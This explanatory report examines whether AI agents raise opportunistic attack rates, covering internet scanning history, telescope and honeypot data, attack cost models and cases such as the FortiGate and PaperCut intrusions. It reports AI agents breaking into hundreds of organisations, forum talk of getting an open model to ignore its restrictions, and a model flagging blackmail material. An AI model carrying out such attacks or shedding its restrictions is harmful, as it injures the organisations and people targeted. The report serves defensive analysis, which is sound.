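# Do AI agents raise the baseline rate of opportunistic attacks on internet-exposed systems?

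## The background of attacks before AI agents

An opportunistic attack is an attempt to break into any computer with a given weakness, rather than one chosen in advance. The targets are exposed hosts, meaning machines and services that anyone on the internet can reach, and attackers automate most of the work. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis et al., 2024), a study of ten years of internet scanning, states that a newly connected machine receives its first unsolicited traffic within seconds.

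An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, runs tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Agents can now take part in opportunistic attacks, and whether they have raised the rate of these attacks matters to anyone deciding how quickly to fix a newly disclosed flaw. To find out, we need to know how high the rate was before agents and how fast it was already changing.

### From scan to break-in

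Every device on the public internet has a numeric address. The older addressing scheme, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all. At each address, services listen on ports numbered from 0 to 65,535. Web servers normally use ports 80 and 443. SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely, uses port 22. Telnet, an older, unencrypted alternative, uses port 23 and still runs on many cheap internet-connected devices.

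Scanning means contacting many addresses to learn which services answer. Most scans use the first step of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections. A client starts a connection by sending a short packet called a SYN, and the reply shows whether the port is open or closed. If the port is open, an ordinary client then confirms the connection and starts exchanging data, but a scanner can stop once it has the reply. Griffioen and colleagues report that these SYN scans make up 98% of unsolicited TCP traffic.

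A scan alone does not give an attacker access. The attacker's program must return to an address that answered, complete the connection and make an exploit attempt, which is a request or login that would give it access if the system had the targeted weakness. Some attempts target a particular software flaw, usually one with an entry (a CVE) in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, while others try common passwords. When an attempt works, the program typically makes the compromised machine download more software. That software may mine cryptocurrency or add the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, which then scans for more victims. The whole sequence can run without anyone looking at the machine.

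Researchers monitor this traffic mainly with network telescopes and honeypots. A network telescope records the traffic sent to a block of unused addresses, all of which is unsolicited. A classical telescope does not respond to that traffic, so it records the scan but misses the attack that might have followed. A honeypot is a decoy system that responds and records what the sender tries next. A reactive telescope falls between the two, accepting connections without imitating a real service.

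Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues built a network telescope that replies to scans, described in *Spoki* (2021). Fast scans that keep no record of what they have sent accounted for more than two-thirds of the SYN packets it received. When the telescope replied, about a third of the scanning hosts came back for a second step. Scan counts are therefore a poor measure of the baseline attack rate, which is the usual number of opportunistic exploit attempts per exposed host per day. Nearly all of the longest records are scan counts.

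### Cheap scanning since 2013

Scanning the whole internet used to take a long time or many machines. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation spent three months using three machines to scan the HTTPS port and collect the security certificates of the world's websites. A year later another group scanned the same port in 25 hours with 25 rented cloud servers.

University of Michigan researchers then released ZMap, a free scanner. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) reported that one ordinary server with a gigabit connection could check a single port on every public IPv4 address in 44 minutes. The paper estimated that ZMap was 1,300 times faster than Nmap, the standard tool of the time, in the best Nmap configuration tested.

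ZMap was faster than Nmap mostly because it did less work for each address. Nmap tracks each connection and resends packets when replies are overdue, whereas ZMap sends one packet per address and keeps no record of it. ZMap goes through the addresses in a shuffled order generated by a simple multiplication, so it has to store only three numbers to keep its place. It also puts a check value in each outgoing packet. Genuine replies return that value, which lets ZMap discard unrelated traffic. One packet per address still found about 98% of listening hosts. The following year, *Zippier ZMap* (Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) presented changes that raised the top speed tenfold.

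In January 2013 a researcher disclosed flaws in software that many routers and other home devices use to find each other on a network. Two weeks later, the Michigan group used ZMap to scan for devices that were still vulnerable, and found 3.4 million in under two hours. The group noted that an attacker could have infected all of them in about the same time, because a single packet was enough to compromise each one.

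Finding every host with a given open port has taken almost no time or money for more than a decade, so AI agents can save attackers little at that step. If agents make a difference, it is more likely to be later, when attackers have to write a working exploit or decide what to do with an unfamiliar system.

*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that use of ZMap grew slowly at first and faster from 2020, and that the tool sent 35% of all internet-wide TCP scan packets in the first quarter of 2024. Most of that traffic came from cloud providers and from security companies, which sell customers up-to-date lists of their own exposed systems. Criminals also use ZMap, and variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets adopted it between 2021 and 2023. Because defenders and attackers can send the same packet, they usually can't be distinguished in telescope data.

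### Twenty years of rising traffic

In the early 2000s, most unsolicited traffic came from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. These worms mainly targeted Windows services. Scans aimed at particular services have since replaced worms as the main source, as Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*.

Merit Network, which runs a large telescope in the United States, has one of the longest continuous records. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) reports slight upward trends in both packets and data volume in this archive between 2006 and 2024. Peaks, meaning readings at least 5% above the long-run average, clustered in 2009 and 2010, and from 2020 their number doubled. The hourly capture files also grew, from an average of about 2 gigabytes until 2019 to 5 gigabytes afterwards.

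About a sixth of that archive's hourly files are missing, more than half of them from 2011 to 2014. In 2018 Merit cut the telescope to around 500,000 addresses. The paper describes this as a 60% reduction, but the original block nominally held 16.8 million addresses, which would make it 97%. The published figures therefore do not give a reliable count of traffic per address. Even so, total traffic rose after the telescope shrank, so traffic per address must have risen faster than the total.

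Ismail and colleagues do not explain the rises. The first cluster of peaks falls in the years when the Conficker worm was spreading, so the worm is a plausible cause, though nobody has tested the link on these data. The ten-year study by Griffioen and colleagues, which the Merit paper cites, provides better evidence for the second cluster. They used a telescope in one place, covering an average of about 71,500 unused addresses, and compared one to two months of data from each year.

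| Year | Scan packets per day (millions) | Separate scans per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 | 33,000 |
| 2016 | 19 | 38,000 |
| 2017 | 45 | 252,000 |
| 2018 | 133 | 137,000 |
| 2019 | 117 | 238,000 |
| 2020 | 283 | 222,000 |
| 2021 | 281 | 290,000 |
| 2022 | 285 | 777,000 |
| 2023 | 402 | 727,000 |
| 2024 | 345 | 1,300,000 |

The number of packets grew about thirtyfold, from roughly 150 per address per day to 4,800, calculated using the telescope's average size. Both figures are too low because the network's operators have blocked Telnet and one Windows file-sharing port since Mirai appeared in 2016. Telnet was by far the busiest port in 2024 at Merit, which had no such block.

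The main cause changed over time. Mirai hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices and set each one to scan continuously for others. By 2017, scans with its signature made up 46.5% of the total. As those botnets declined, fast scanning tools took over, and around 2020 a single tool, Masscan, was sending 81% of the packets. The table shows a jump between 2019 and 2020, when peaks also doubled at Merit, an unrelated telescope.

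After 2020 the growth in packets slowed, while the number of separate scans kept rising. Griffioen and colleagues attribute this to operators splitting single jobs among many machines. Organisations that scan openly, for research or business, also expanded, and several now cover all 65,536 ports. Over the whole dataset, such organisations made up 0.16% of the sources but sent almost a third of the packets.

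The steepest part of this rise, from 2015 to 2020, came before language models could operate tools. Attributing a higher count in 2026 than in 2020 to AI agents requires showing that the older causes had stopped raising the count. Comparisons over short periods are also unreliable, because in more than half of the large address blocks that Griffioen and colleagues tracked as sources, scanning on average doubled or halved from one week to the next.

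A few sources can also change the total. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the busiest 1% of source addresses sent 81% of the packets in ten days of Merit data from January 2025. The count depends on the sensor's position as well. In April 2025, Kempen and colleagues recorded about 17,000 packets per address per day at 336 silent addresses in commercial clouds, several times the figure from the older telescope.

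Scanning has meanwhile spread to IPv6, the newer addressing scheme. IPv6 has too many addresses for a scanner to try them all, which for years gave its users some protection. Scanners now collect addresses from domain-name records, public logs of website certificates, announcements of new routes and shared lists of responsive hosts. Some also guess nearby addresses that are likely to be in use.

Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, measured IPv6 scanning at a large content delivery network, a company whose servers deliver other people's websites. Scan packets reaching 230,000 of its machines rose from 10–60 million a week in January 2022 to about a billion a week in January 2024. One or two sources often dominated the traffic at the start, but by the end it came from a broad range of sources.

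The same group tested what attracts scanners, using empty IPv6 blocks at an internet provider in southern Asia. Traffic jumped as soon as they announced a block to the rest of the internet. In one block that also held honeypots, it rose about tenfold when they added addresses to a shared list, and tenfold again when they registered certificates. When they withdrew the announcements for two other blocks, scanning there almost stopped within hours. Ordinary software was therefore already following public data closely and choosing its targets from it. Over 90% of the traffic consisted of simple checks for whether an address would respond, not exploit attempts.

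### The baseline in late 2025

The best recent count of something closer to actual attacks comes from GreyNoise (2026), a company with sensors in more than 80 countries. In the 162 days from 23 July to 31 December 2025, those sensors logged 2.97 billion malicious sessions, about 212 a second, from 3.8 million source addresses. A session is one recorded exchange between a source and a sensor. GreyNoise left out scanners it knows to be benign and any traffic whose source address the sender could have forged, so its count should largely exclude the openly declared scanning that fills the telescopes.

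The web page for GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) calls these sessions "exploitation attempts". That label is too broad, because the sessions include large campaigns that only searched for login pages. The total also adds up sessions from many sensors, so it is not a rate per host.

SSH accounts for the largest share of sessions. Port 22 alone drew more than 639 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Edge systems take the brunt of internet-wide exploitation attempts*. Much SSH traffic of this kind is password guessing. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center reported that a home honeypot running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, logged over 20 million SSH guesses in about 100 days to late May 2026, or some 200,000 a day.

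Botnets can change such figures quickly. GreyNoise tracked a botnet that guessed passwords for remote-desktop services in the United States. It grew from 2,000 addresses to 300,000 in 72 days, and most of the addresses were home connections in Brazil and Argentina.

Old flaws also still draw traffic. Vulnerabilities catalogued before 2015 drew 7.3 million sessions, four times as many as those from 2023 and 2024 combined. Most of those 7.3 million sessions involved one flaw from 1999, in software that displays programs' windows across a network. GreyNoise points out that two other flaws more than a decade old also produce measurable traffic.

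All the pre-2015 flaws together account for 0.25% of the sessions, and the 2023–2024 flaws for 0.06%. A single flaw from 2025, React2Shell, drew 5.93 million sessions, nearly as many as all the pre-2015 flaws combined. If attacks on every 2023–2024 flaw doubled, the total number of sessions would rise by only about 0.06%. The total is therefore a poor measure of AI agents' effect if they mainly help attackers exploit recent flaws.

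### How long one flaw lasts

Scanning for a new vulnerability usually surges after disclosure and then declines. Griffioen and colleagues examined ten disclosures that set off such a surge, and in each case activity on the affected port returned to its usual level within weeks. But total activity on a port is a coarse measure, and attempts to exploit the vulnerability can continue at a lower level for years without visibly raising it.

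Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, is a flaw in a free component that many Java programs use to write their logs. It let attackers take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tracked its exploitation for almost four years in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*. Their telescope, a set of 209 internet addresses in India, accepts connections on every port and keeps each one open for five seconds, long enough to receive the visitor's first request.

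By the end of October 2025, the telescope had recorded 704,407 connections with Log4Shell attempts. About 93% carried instructions to run commands or fetch further software, so these were attempts to break in and not just tests for the weakness. For this one flaw, each address received an average of about 2.4 attempts per day. The total of around 500 a day is still a tiny part of the roughly 7 million connections the telescope accepts daily.

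Attempts peaked in 2023, well after most careful owners had installed the fix, and 2025 was the second busiest year. A press estimate from December 2023 put the number of potentially vulnerable servers at 125,000, so there were still victims to find. But the yearly totals are a poor measure of how many attackers were interested, because a few machines running an old exploit can make most of a year's attempts. In the first month the attempts came from many countries. In 2023 six addresses in Poland made about 404,000 attempts, 95% of that year's total, and in 2025 two dozen addresses in Germany made nearly 99% of that year's.

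## Three meanings of "more attacks", and why AI might cause each

The two dozen German addresses behind nearly all of the Log4Shell attempts in 2025 greatly raised that year's count. They may still have broken into very few servers, because repeating an old exploit doesn't make it work on a patched machine. So it matters what people mean by "more attacks".

"More attacks" may mean an increase in traffic volume, the baseline attack rate, or the compromise rate. Traffic volume is all the unsolicited packets and connections that reach an address. The baseline attack rate includes only exploit attempts, not scans. The compromise rate is the number of successful break-ins per exposed host per day, which is what a machine's owner ultimately cares about.

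To work out the compromise rate, take one weakness and multiply three numbers: how many attempts on it a host receives each day, the chance that the host has it, and the chance that an attempt then succeeds. Adding up the results for every weakness *j* gives the compromise rate *h*:

*h* = sum over *j* of (attempts per day on *j*) × (chance the host has *j*) × (chance an attempt on *j* then succeeds)

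The baseline attack rate is the first factor alone, added up over all weaknesses. Attackers can therefore raise the compromise rate without making more attempts, either by choosing weaknesses that more hosts have or by making each attempt more likely to work.

Suppose a host receives 1,000 scripted attempts a day and AI agents add ten better ones. These numbers are invented. The chance of success combines the last two factors.

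| Source | Attempts per day | Chance that each succeeds | Expected break-ins per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| AI agents | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Both | 1,010 | | 0.002 |

A host's traffic can rise by 1% while its compromise rate doubles, from one break-in every 1,000 days to one every 500. Nobody would notice the extra 1% in records where scanning from a large address block often doubles or halves within a week. Conversely, if a botnet sent the same host another 1,000 attempts a day to exploit a 1999 flaw that the host doesn't have, the attack rate would double but the compromise rate would not change.

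The 1% figure assumes that an agent's attempt causes about as much traffic as a script's, but an agent's attempt may cause far more. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack decoy web services in a laboratory. The agents sent an average of 31 requests to simple decoys and 79 to decoys run by a language model. A sensor that counts requests could record ten such visits as several hundred events.

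The chances in the table are also averages over many hosts. A particular host either has a given flaw or doesn't, and more attempts on a flaw it lacks will all fail. Agents endanger a host that has survived years of scripted attacks only if they try something the scripts have not.

### The argument for a rise

The argument that AI agents raise the baseline attack rate depends on four premises. Agents reduce the labour and skill that an attack needs. Attackers attempt an attack more often when it needs less of both. They make the extra attempts against arbitrary exposed hosts as well as chosen victims. These attempts add to the older automated attacks, which continue as before.

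*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) models the value of an attack to a criminal as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly concentrated on popular software. If language models cut the development cost, less popular software becomes worth attacking too, and hosts that run it would start to receive attempts on weaknesses that attackers had not tried on them before.

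### Labour and skill

The clearest evidence that agents reduce the skill required comes from RAND, an American research institute. In an earlier RAND study, people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of hacking exercises. Almost nobody solved the harder ones, even among those with some security background. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With prompts that contained no real security knowledge, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no defenders to notice and respond.

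Costs in other tests are similarly low. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites with flaws that imitated real incidents. Agents using models from mid-to-late 2025 broke into nine. The average cost per success, including failed runs, was under $1 for six of the sites and between $1 and $10 for the other three. These figures cover only the model, not building the agent or paying anyone to supervise it.

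Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap* (2026) compares under $50 in model costs for the same tests with nearly $100,000 for human researchers. This probably overstates the saving, because the higher figure may be what companies paid for the discoveries rather than the cost of the labour. The bounties Wiz and Irregular list for eight of the original flaws total $92,300. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives a smaller ratio between human and AI costs. Its cheaper agent cost $18.21 an hour, or about $38,000 for a year of full-time work, while an average American penetration tester earns $125,000 a year. A second version of the agent cost $59 an hour, which saves almost nothing.

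But few opportunistic attackers hire penetration testers. They mostly run scripts written by others, which are already cheap and easy to use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied AI use in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found that beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Skilled users saved some time, mostly on ordinary programming. It found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

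Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that successful criminals may not post about their methods, but argue that anyone with a working method would have good reason to advertise it, since the forums are also marketplaces. A bigger limitation is that their data end in late 2025 and much of the discussion is about chatbots, whereas the agents RAND tested in April 2026 could write and run the script themselves.

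The forum users also complained that commercial models' safeguards were getting harder to bypass, and that the models they could run on their own machines were much worse. The second complaint is less true now. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a British government finding that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. In June, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get one such model, GLM-5.2, to ignore its restrictions.

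Forum talk is weak evidence of actual attacks, but there are some cases. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague instructions and let it research exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. So by mid-2026 agents could clearly supply the skill an ordinary attack needs. It is much less certain how many attackers had switched to them.

### Cheap packets and expensive model calls

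Tools like ZMap had already made scanning almost free, so agents can save attackers money only after a host has answered. At that stage, an agent costs more than a script, whose requests cost practically nothing. In tests by Vero and colleagues, an agent's visit often cost less than $1, including the models that ran both the agent and the decoy. At $1 a visit, sending an agent to every IPv4 address would cost about $4.3 billion.

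The worked example has the same problem. An attempt is profitable only if the chance of success times the value of a break-in exceeds the cost of the attempt. If each of the agents' attempts costs $1 and one in 10,000 succeeds, the attacker spends $10,000 per break-in. Hardly any home routers or small websites are worth that much. If a break-in is worth $100, at least one attempt in 100 would have to succeed for the attacker to break even.

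Attackers can meet that condition by using cheap tools to search for targets. A scanner finds the hosts that respond, a simple check picks out those that look vulnerable, and the agent visits only these. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an attacker with a list of apparently vulnerable hosts and a fixed budget. The agent repeatedly decides whether to spend more on a host or leave, aiming to compromise as many real machines as the budget allows.

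On a list like that, the chance of success could be much higher than one in 10,000. When Vero and colleagues gave their agents real applications with deliberate flaws, the agents exploited 59% to 99% of them, depending on the agent. The agents had a description of each application's interface, which an attacker from the internet would often lack. But when the researchers gave one agent only the address, its success rate barely changed and its costs rose by about a quarter. Even if only one visit in ten succeeded on real shortlisted hosts, a break-in would cost $10. Vero and colleagues caution that their results don't extend to large-scale untargeted attacks.

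Model prices are also falling. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that a million output tokens (the units of text a model produces) cost $60 for OpenAI's leading reasoning model in January 2025 and $8 for its successor five months later. Newer systems use more tokens, so the cost of a whole task falls more slowly than the price per token. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that as models get cheaper, attackers will be able to profit from attacks that rarely succeed if they make enough of them. At one cent per attempt, a break-in in the worked example would cost $100, and some of those attacks would become profitable. At 2026 prices, the argument is much stronger for shortlisted hosts than for the internet at large.

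### What criminals can do with more victims

Attackers earn nothing from a break-in until they turn it into money. Hughes and colleagues argue that cybercrime is often limited by mundane work such as administration, customer service and getting the money out. A ransomware group that already has access to more companies than it can negotiate with gains little from cheaper break-ins. Botnet operators compete for the same vulnerable devices, so more operators could mean more attempts on each device without an increase in the total number of devices under their control.

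AI may ease some of these limits too. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model runs a ransomware attack from start to finish for about $0.70. By 2025 the average ransom exceeded $2 million, and gangs preferred a few large victims to many small ones. *Ransomware 3.0* argues that automation would make attacks on small victims profitable as well.

Carlini and colleagues tested one part of this, searching stolen files for valuable material, on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, and less than 70% of what it flagged was correct. The model also identified an executive's affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. In 2025, searching for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with a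 model and $1.50 with the conventional tool.

Neither experiment involved collecting a payment, the stage where banks and police obstruct attackers. This obstacle probably matters most for ransomware. It matters less for malware that mines cryptocurrency, because the attacker starts earning money from a hijacked machine without having to deal with its owner.

### Which hosts get the extra attempts

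If every visit costs money, attackers will direct most of the extra attempts at hosts that look vulnerable or whose owners look able to pay. This targeting is still opportunistic when the attacker starts from a weakness and attacks whichever hosts have it. But an average over all exposed hosts could hide a large increase for a few of them.

Agents from 2025 were also poor at choosing their own targets. When Wiz Research and Irregular gave agents a whole domain with many sites instead of one site at a time, the agents jumped between sites, found fewer of the flaws, and cost 2 to 2.5 times as much per success. The companies concluded that trying an agent on a host already known to be vulnerable clearly makes economic sense, while mass scanning needs "a different cost calculation".

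They also tried an agent on a real incident. After about an hour and 500 actions, it had failed to find how the intruder got in. In five minutes, a human investigator then ran an ordinary tool with a list of 350,000 common page addresses, found an exposed administration page and logged in with the default password. Opportunistic scripts have always been good at guessing from a long list, so an attacker would do better to give the agent such a tool than to replace the tool with the agent. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the result is a poor guide to how well agents choose targets in late 2026.

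Carlini and colleagues' reasoning about unpopular software suggests that some of the increase would fall on hosts that attackers used to ignore. A honeypot that imitates only well-known products would miss those attacks.

### Addition or replacement

A typical script tries its whole collection of exploits on every web server it finds, including many for software that the server doesn't run. An agent can first check what software the server runs. In one of the Wiz and Irregular tests, an agent recognised a site's underlying software from the format of an error message and found the secret it was looking for in six steps. Attackers who switched to such agents could send far fewer requests that have no chance of working.

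If agents completely replaced the scripts in the worked example, attempts would drop from 1,000 a day to ten and the compromise rate would stay the same. With 20 agent attempts a day, the compromise rate would double even though traffic had fallen by 98%. A flat or falling attack count therefore does not prove that agents have had no effect.

AI agents are unlikely to replace older attack scripts completely, because an old script costs almost nothing to leave running. Some scripts run on hijacked devices that keep attacking even if their operator has found something better. The long run of Log4Shell attempts fits this pattern. Hughes and colleagues point out that mature scripts are often cheaper than new AI tools, which is another reason to expect attackers to keep them. For at least some years, most attack traffic from agents should add to the older traffic rather than replace it.

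### Agents that attack, and AI that supplies the exploit

AI can also add attacks without any agent contacting the victim. An attacker can use a model once, to find a new vulnerability or write an exploit for a known one, and then load the result into an ordinary scanner. The scanner can then attack any number of hosts without further use of the model.

When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the fixes for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. The model produced eight working exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An attacker who used a $2,000 exploit on 100,000 hosts would pay two cents per host. The exploit is cheaper than agents at $1 a visit once there are more than 2,000 targets.

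Weaker models can do some of this work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

None of these exploits lets an attacker compromise a server just by connecting to it. The Windows flaws give extra privileges to someone who already has access to the machine, and the Firefox exploits work only if a user opens a malicious page. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers software closer to what exposed hosts run, since many web servers use Node.js packages. Its system looked for flaws and confirmed them with working exploits, for an average of nine cents per package. Even these flaws endanger a host only if its application passes a visitor's input to the faulty code.

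*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against treating a bug, a demonstration and a dependable exploit as the same product. A model may find a bug for cents, but that doesn't make a dependable exploit equally cheap. Xiao and colleagues also note that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. These steps are a smaller obstacle for opportunistic attackers, who can tolerate many failures and already have scanners that find and contact targets cheaply.

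Criminals have already tried this approach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a plan for mass attacks using a previously unknown flaw in a popular web-based administration tool. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because of textbook-style explanations in the code and an invented severity score. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, but the attacker still needed a valid password, which would have kept the chance of success low on most hosts. Google alerted the tool's developers and may have stopped the attack before it began, so the case is good evidence of intent but may not have added to the attack rate.

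Defenders use the same abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, shipped fixes. Each fix protects the machines that install it, but attackers can study it to learn how to attack those that don't, so the effect on break-ins depends on how quickly owners update.

Honeypots might detect AI agents by their behavior, but an ordinary scanner using an AI-written exploit may produce traffic with no trace of AI. AI could therefore cause a large rise in attacks while identifiable agents remained rare.

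### A forecast to test

In May 2025, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. "Almost certainly" is the strongest term on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. The NCSC was equally confident that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation, which had already fallen to days, would shrink further.

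The NCSC thought AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and exploits was highly likely to be the most significant development. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. Simple attacks could still become much more common, and the NCSC expected AI to help novices with opportunistic ones, though from a low base.

It gives no figure for the rise and doesn't define the volume of attacks. Nor did the NCSC's January 2024 forecast, which said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. On the telescope that Griffioen and colleagues used, the number of separate scans rose by 79% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of packets fell by 14%. Checking the forecast against that telescope could therefore give opposite results, depending on whether volume was measured in scans or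 packets.

A fairer test of the 2025 forecast would measure whether exploit attempts per exposed host on recently disclosed flaws are rising faster than they did before AI could plausibly have contributed. It would need to include attempts from ordinary scanners, because the NCSC expects better exploits to have the largest effect. It would also need to report updated and outdated systems separately. The NCSC expects a "digital divide" between owners who keep up and a larger group who don't, and an average over both could stay level while the second group became much worse off.

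## What counts as an AI-driven attack

People call an attack "AI-driven" both when a criminal asked a chatbot for help with a script and when software broke into hundreds of organisations almost unattended. An AI agent contacts the victim in only some of these attacks. Finding out whether agents have raised the baseline attack rate requires separating these cases and asking how the reporter knows that AI took part.

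### Four degrees of involvement

| Degree | What the AI does | What people do | What a target could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-built tool | Helps write a scanner or an exploit | Run the finished tool, which no longer needs the model | Ordinary scripted requests |
| AI-planned campaign | Suggests steps and commands | Carry out the plan | Familiar tools, used at a human pace |
| Supervised agent | Runs tools, reads the results and picks the next step | Approve or redirect it at important points | Fast actions that adapt to each reply, perhaps with long pauses |
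| Mostly autonomous agent | Runs most stages of the attack | Set a goal and check progress | Fast actions that adapt to each reply, possibly on many hosts at once |

A target can record only the traffic that reaches it, so an AI-written scanner looks like any other. An agent is easier to recognise because it reacts to what it finds. But supervision takes place between the operator and the agent, where the target can't observe it. A one-minute pause, for example, may mean that a person was making a decision or that the model was slow.

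A target needs a lot of evidence to tell that an intruder is an AI agent. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes an intruder on a honeypot run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that imitated a server offering tools to AI agents. The intruder asked for the list of tools and correctly used one to steal credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools. A fixed script could have matched the pace but could not have used tools it had never seen. AWS still had only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

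Most exposed hosts never record that much evidence. If a patched server rejects the first exploit attempt, its logs may hold only that one request, and an agent's request can be identical to a script's.

Attackers may also use AI to different degrees at different stages of one campaign. The exploit attempt is the stage that matters for the baseline attack rate. An attack is agent-run if an agent chooses and sends the attempts, and AI-assisted if a model only helped to prepare them. Neither label means that AI caused the attack, since the same attacker might have carried it out with older tools.

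### The FortiGate break-ins

FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, the attacker searched the internet for the devices' management pages and tried commonly reused passwords. The devices required only a password to log in, and AWS did not see the attacker use any flaw in FortiGate software.

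AWS learned that the attacker was using AI because the attacker had carelessly left a server publicly accessible. The server held the attack tools, configurations stolen from victims, and attack plans written by AI. The plans listed steps in order of priority, with time estimates and expected chances of success. The attacker had also given a model the complete internal layout of one victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into more of it.

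Other parts of the account are inferences. AWS concluded that a model had written the code because the comments merely repeated function names and more effort had gone into formatting than into making the program work well. AWS also judged that the attacker was one person or a small group with limited skill, who had reached a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team.

The attacker's notes support the judgement about skill, since they record repeated failures when a target was patched or a plan didn't fit what the attacker found. The judgement about scale is less well supported. Scripts were guessing passwords on exposed login pages long before language models existed, and AWS does not estimate how many devices the same person would have reached without AI.

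The case combines AI-built tools with an AI-planned campaign. AWS does not describe any agent acting on its own against the firewalls. A firewall's owner would have seen login attempts and then a successful login. Once inside a network, the attacker ran a custom scouting tool, whose source code AWS judged to be AI-written, alongside free, well-known programs that professional testers also use. The scouting tool relied on two such programs, so its traffic probably looked much like theirs.

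### PaperCut, August 2026

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an attack on PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 31 August 2026 an attacker used AI to develop exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, then sent hundreds of AI agents against organisations that ran it. The agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

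The agents got much further with some victims than with others. They collected credentials from 280 installations and deeper system secrets from 147. At only 12 organisations, they became domain administrator, which gives control of the whole Windows network. At one of these, an American high school, this took seven minutes from the first access.

After the full launch, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but a script with a working exploit could match that speed without agents. The preparation is better evidence of what AI contributed, because the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours.

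GreyNoise states as fact that the attacker used agents. It describes the attacker's workspace and private test network, which victims' logs could hardly have revealed, so it must have had some view of the attacker's own systems. It does not explain how it got that view, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it recorded from what it inferred.

GreyNoise is less certain on other points. It calls the attacker "likely" Russian-speaking, says the campaign "appears" opportunistic, and does not know why the attacker wanted access. Almost half the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to PaperCut's customer base.

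The attacker also had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but 20 of the 440 victims were in eight of those countries. GreyNoise says the agents strayed from their instructions, but admits it doesn't know why. Wrong locations in the attacker's target list could have had the same effect.

This campaign counts as agent-run because agents carried out the break-ins themselves. It is less clear how much supervision they had. Some victims saw no further activity for days, which GreyNoise attributes to the attacker's inaction. That suggests a person was still deciding which victims to pursue.

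### Check Point servers, October 2026

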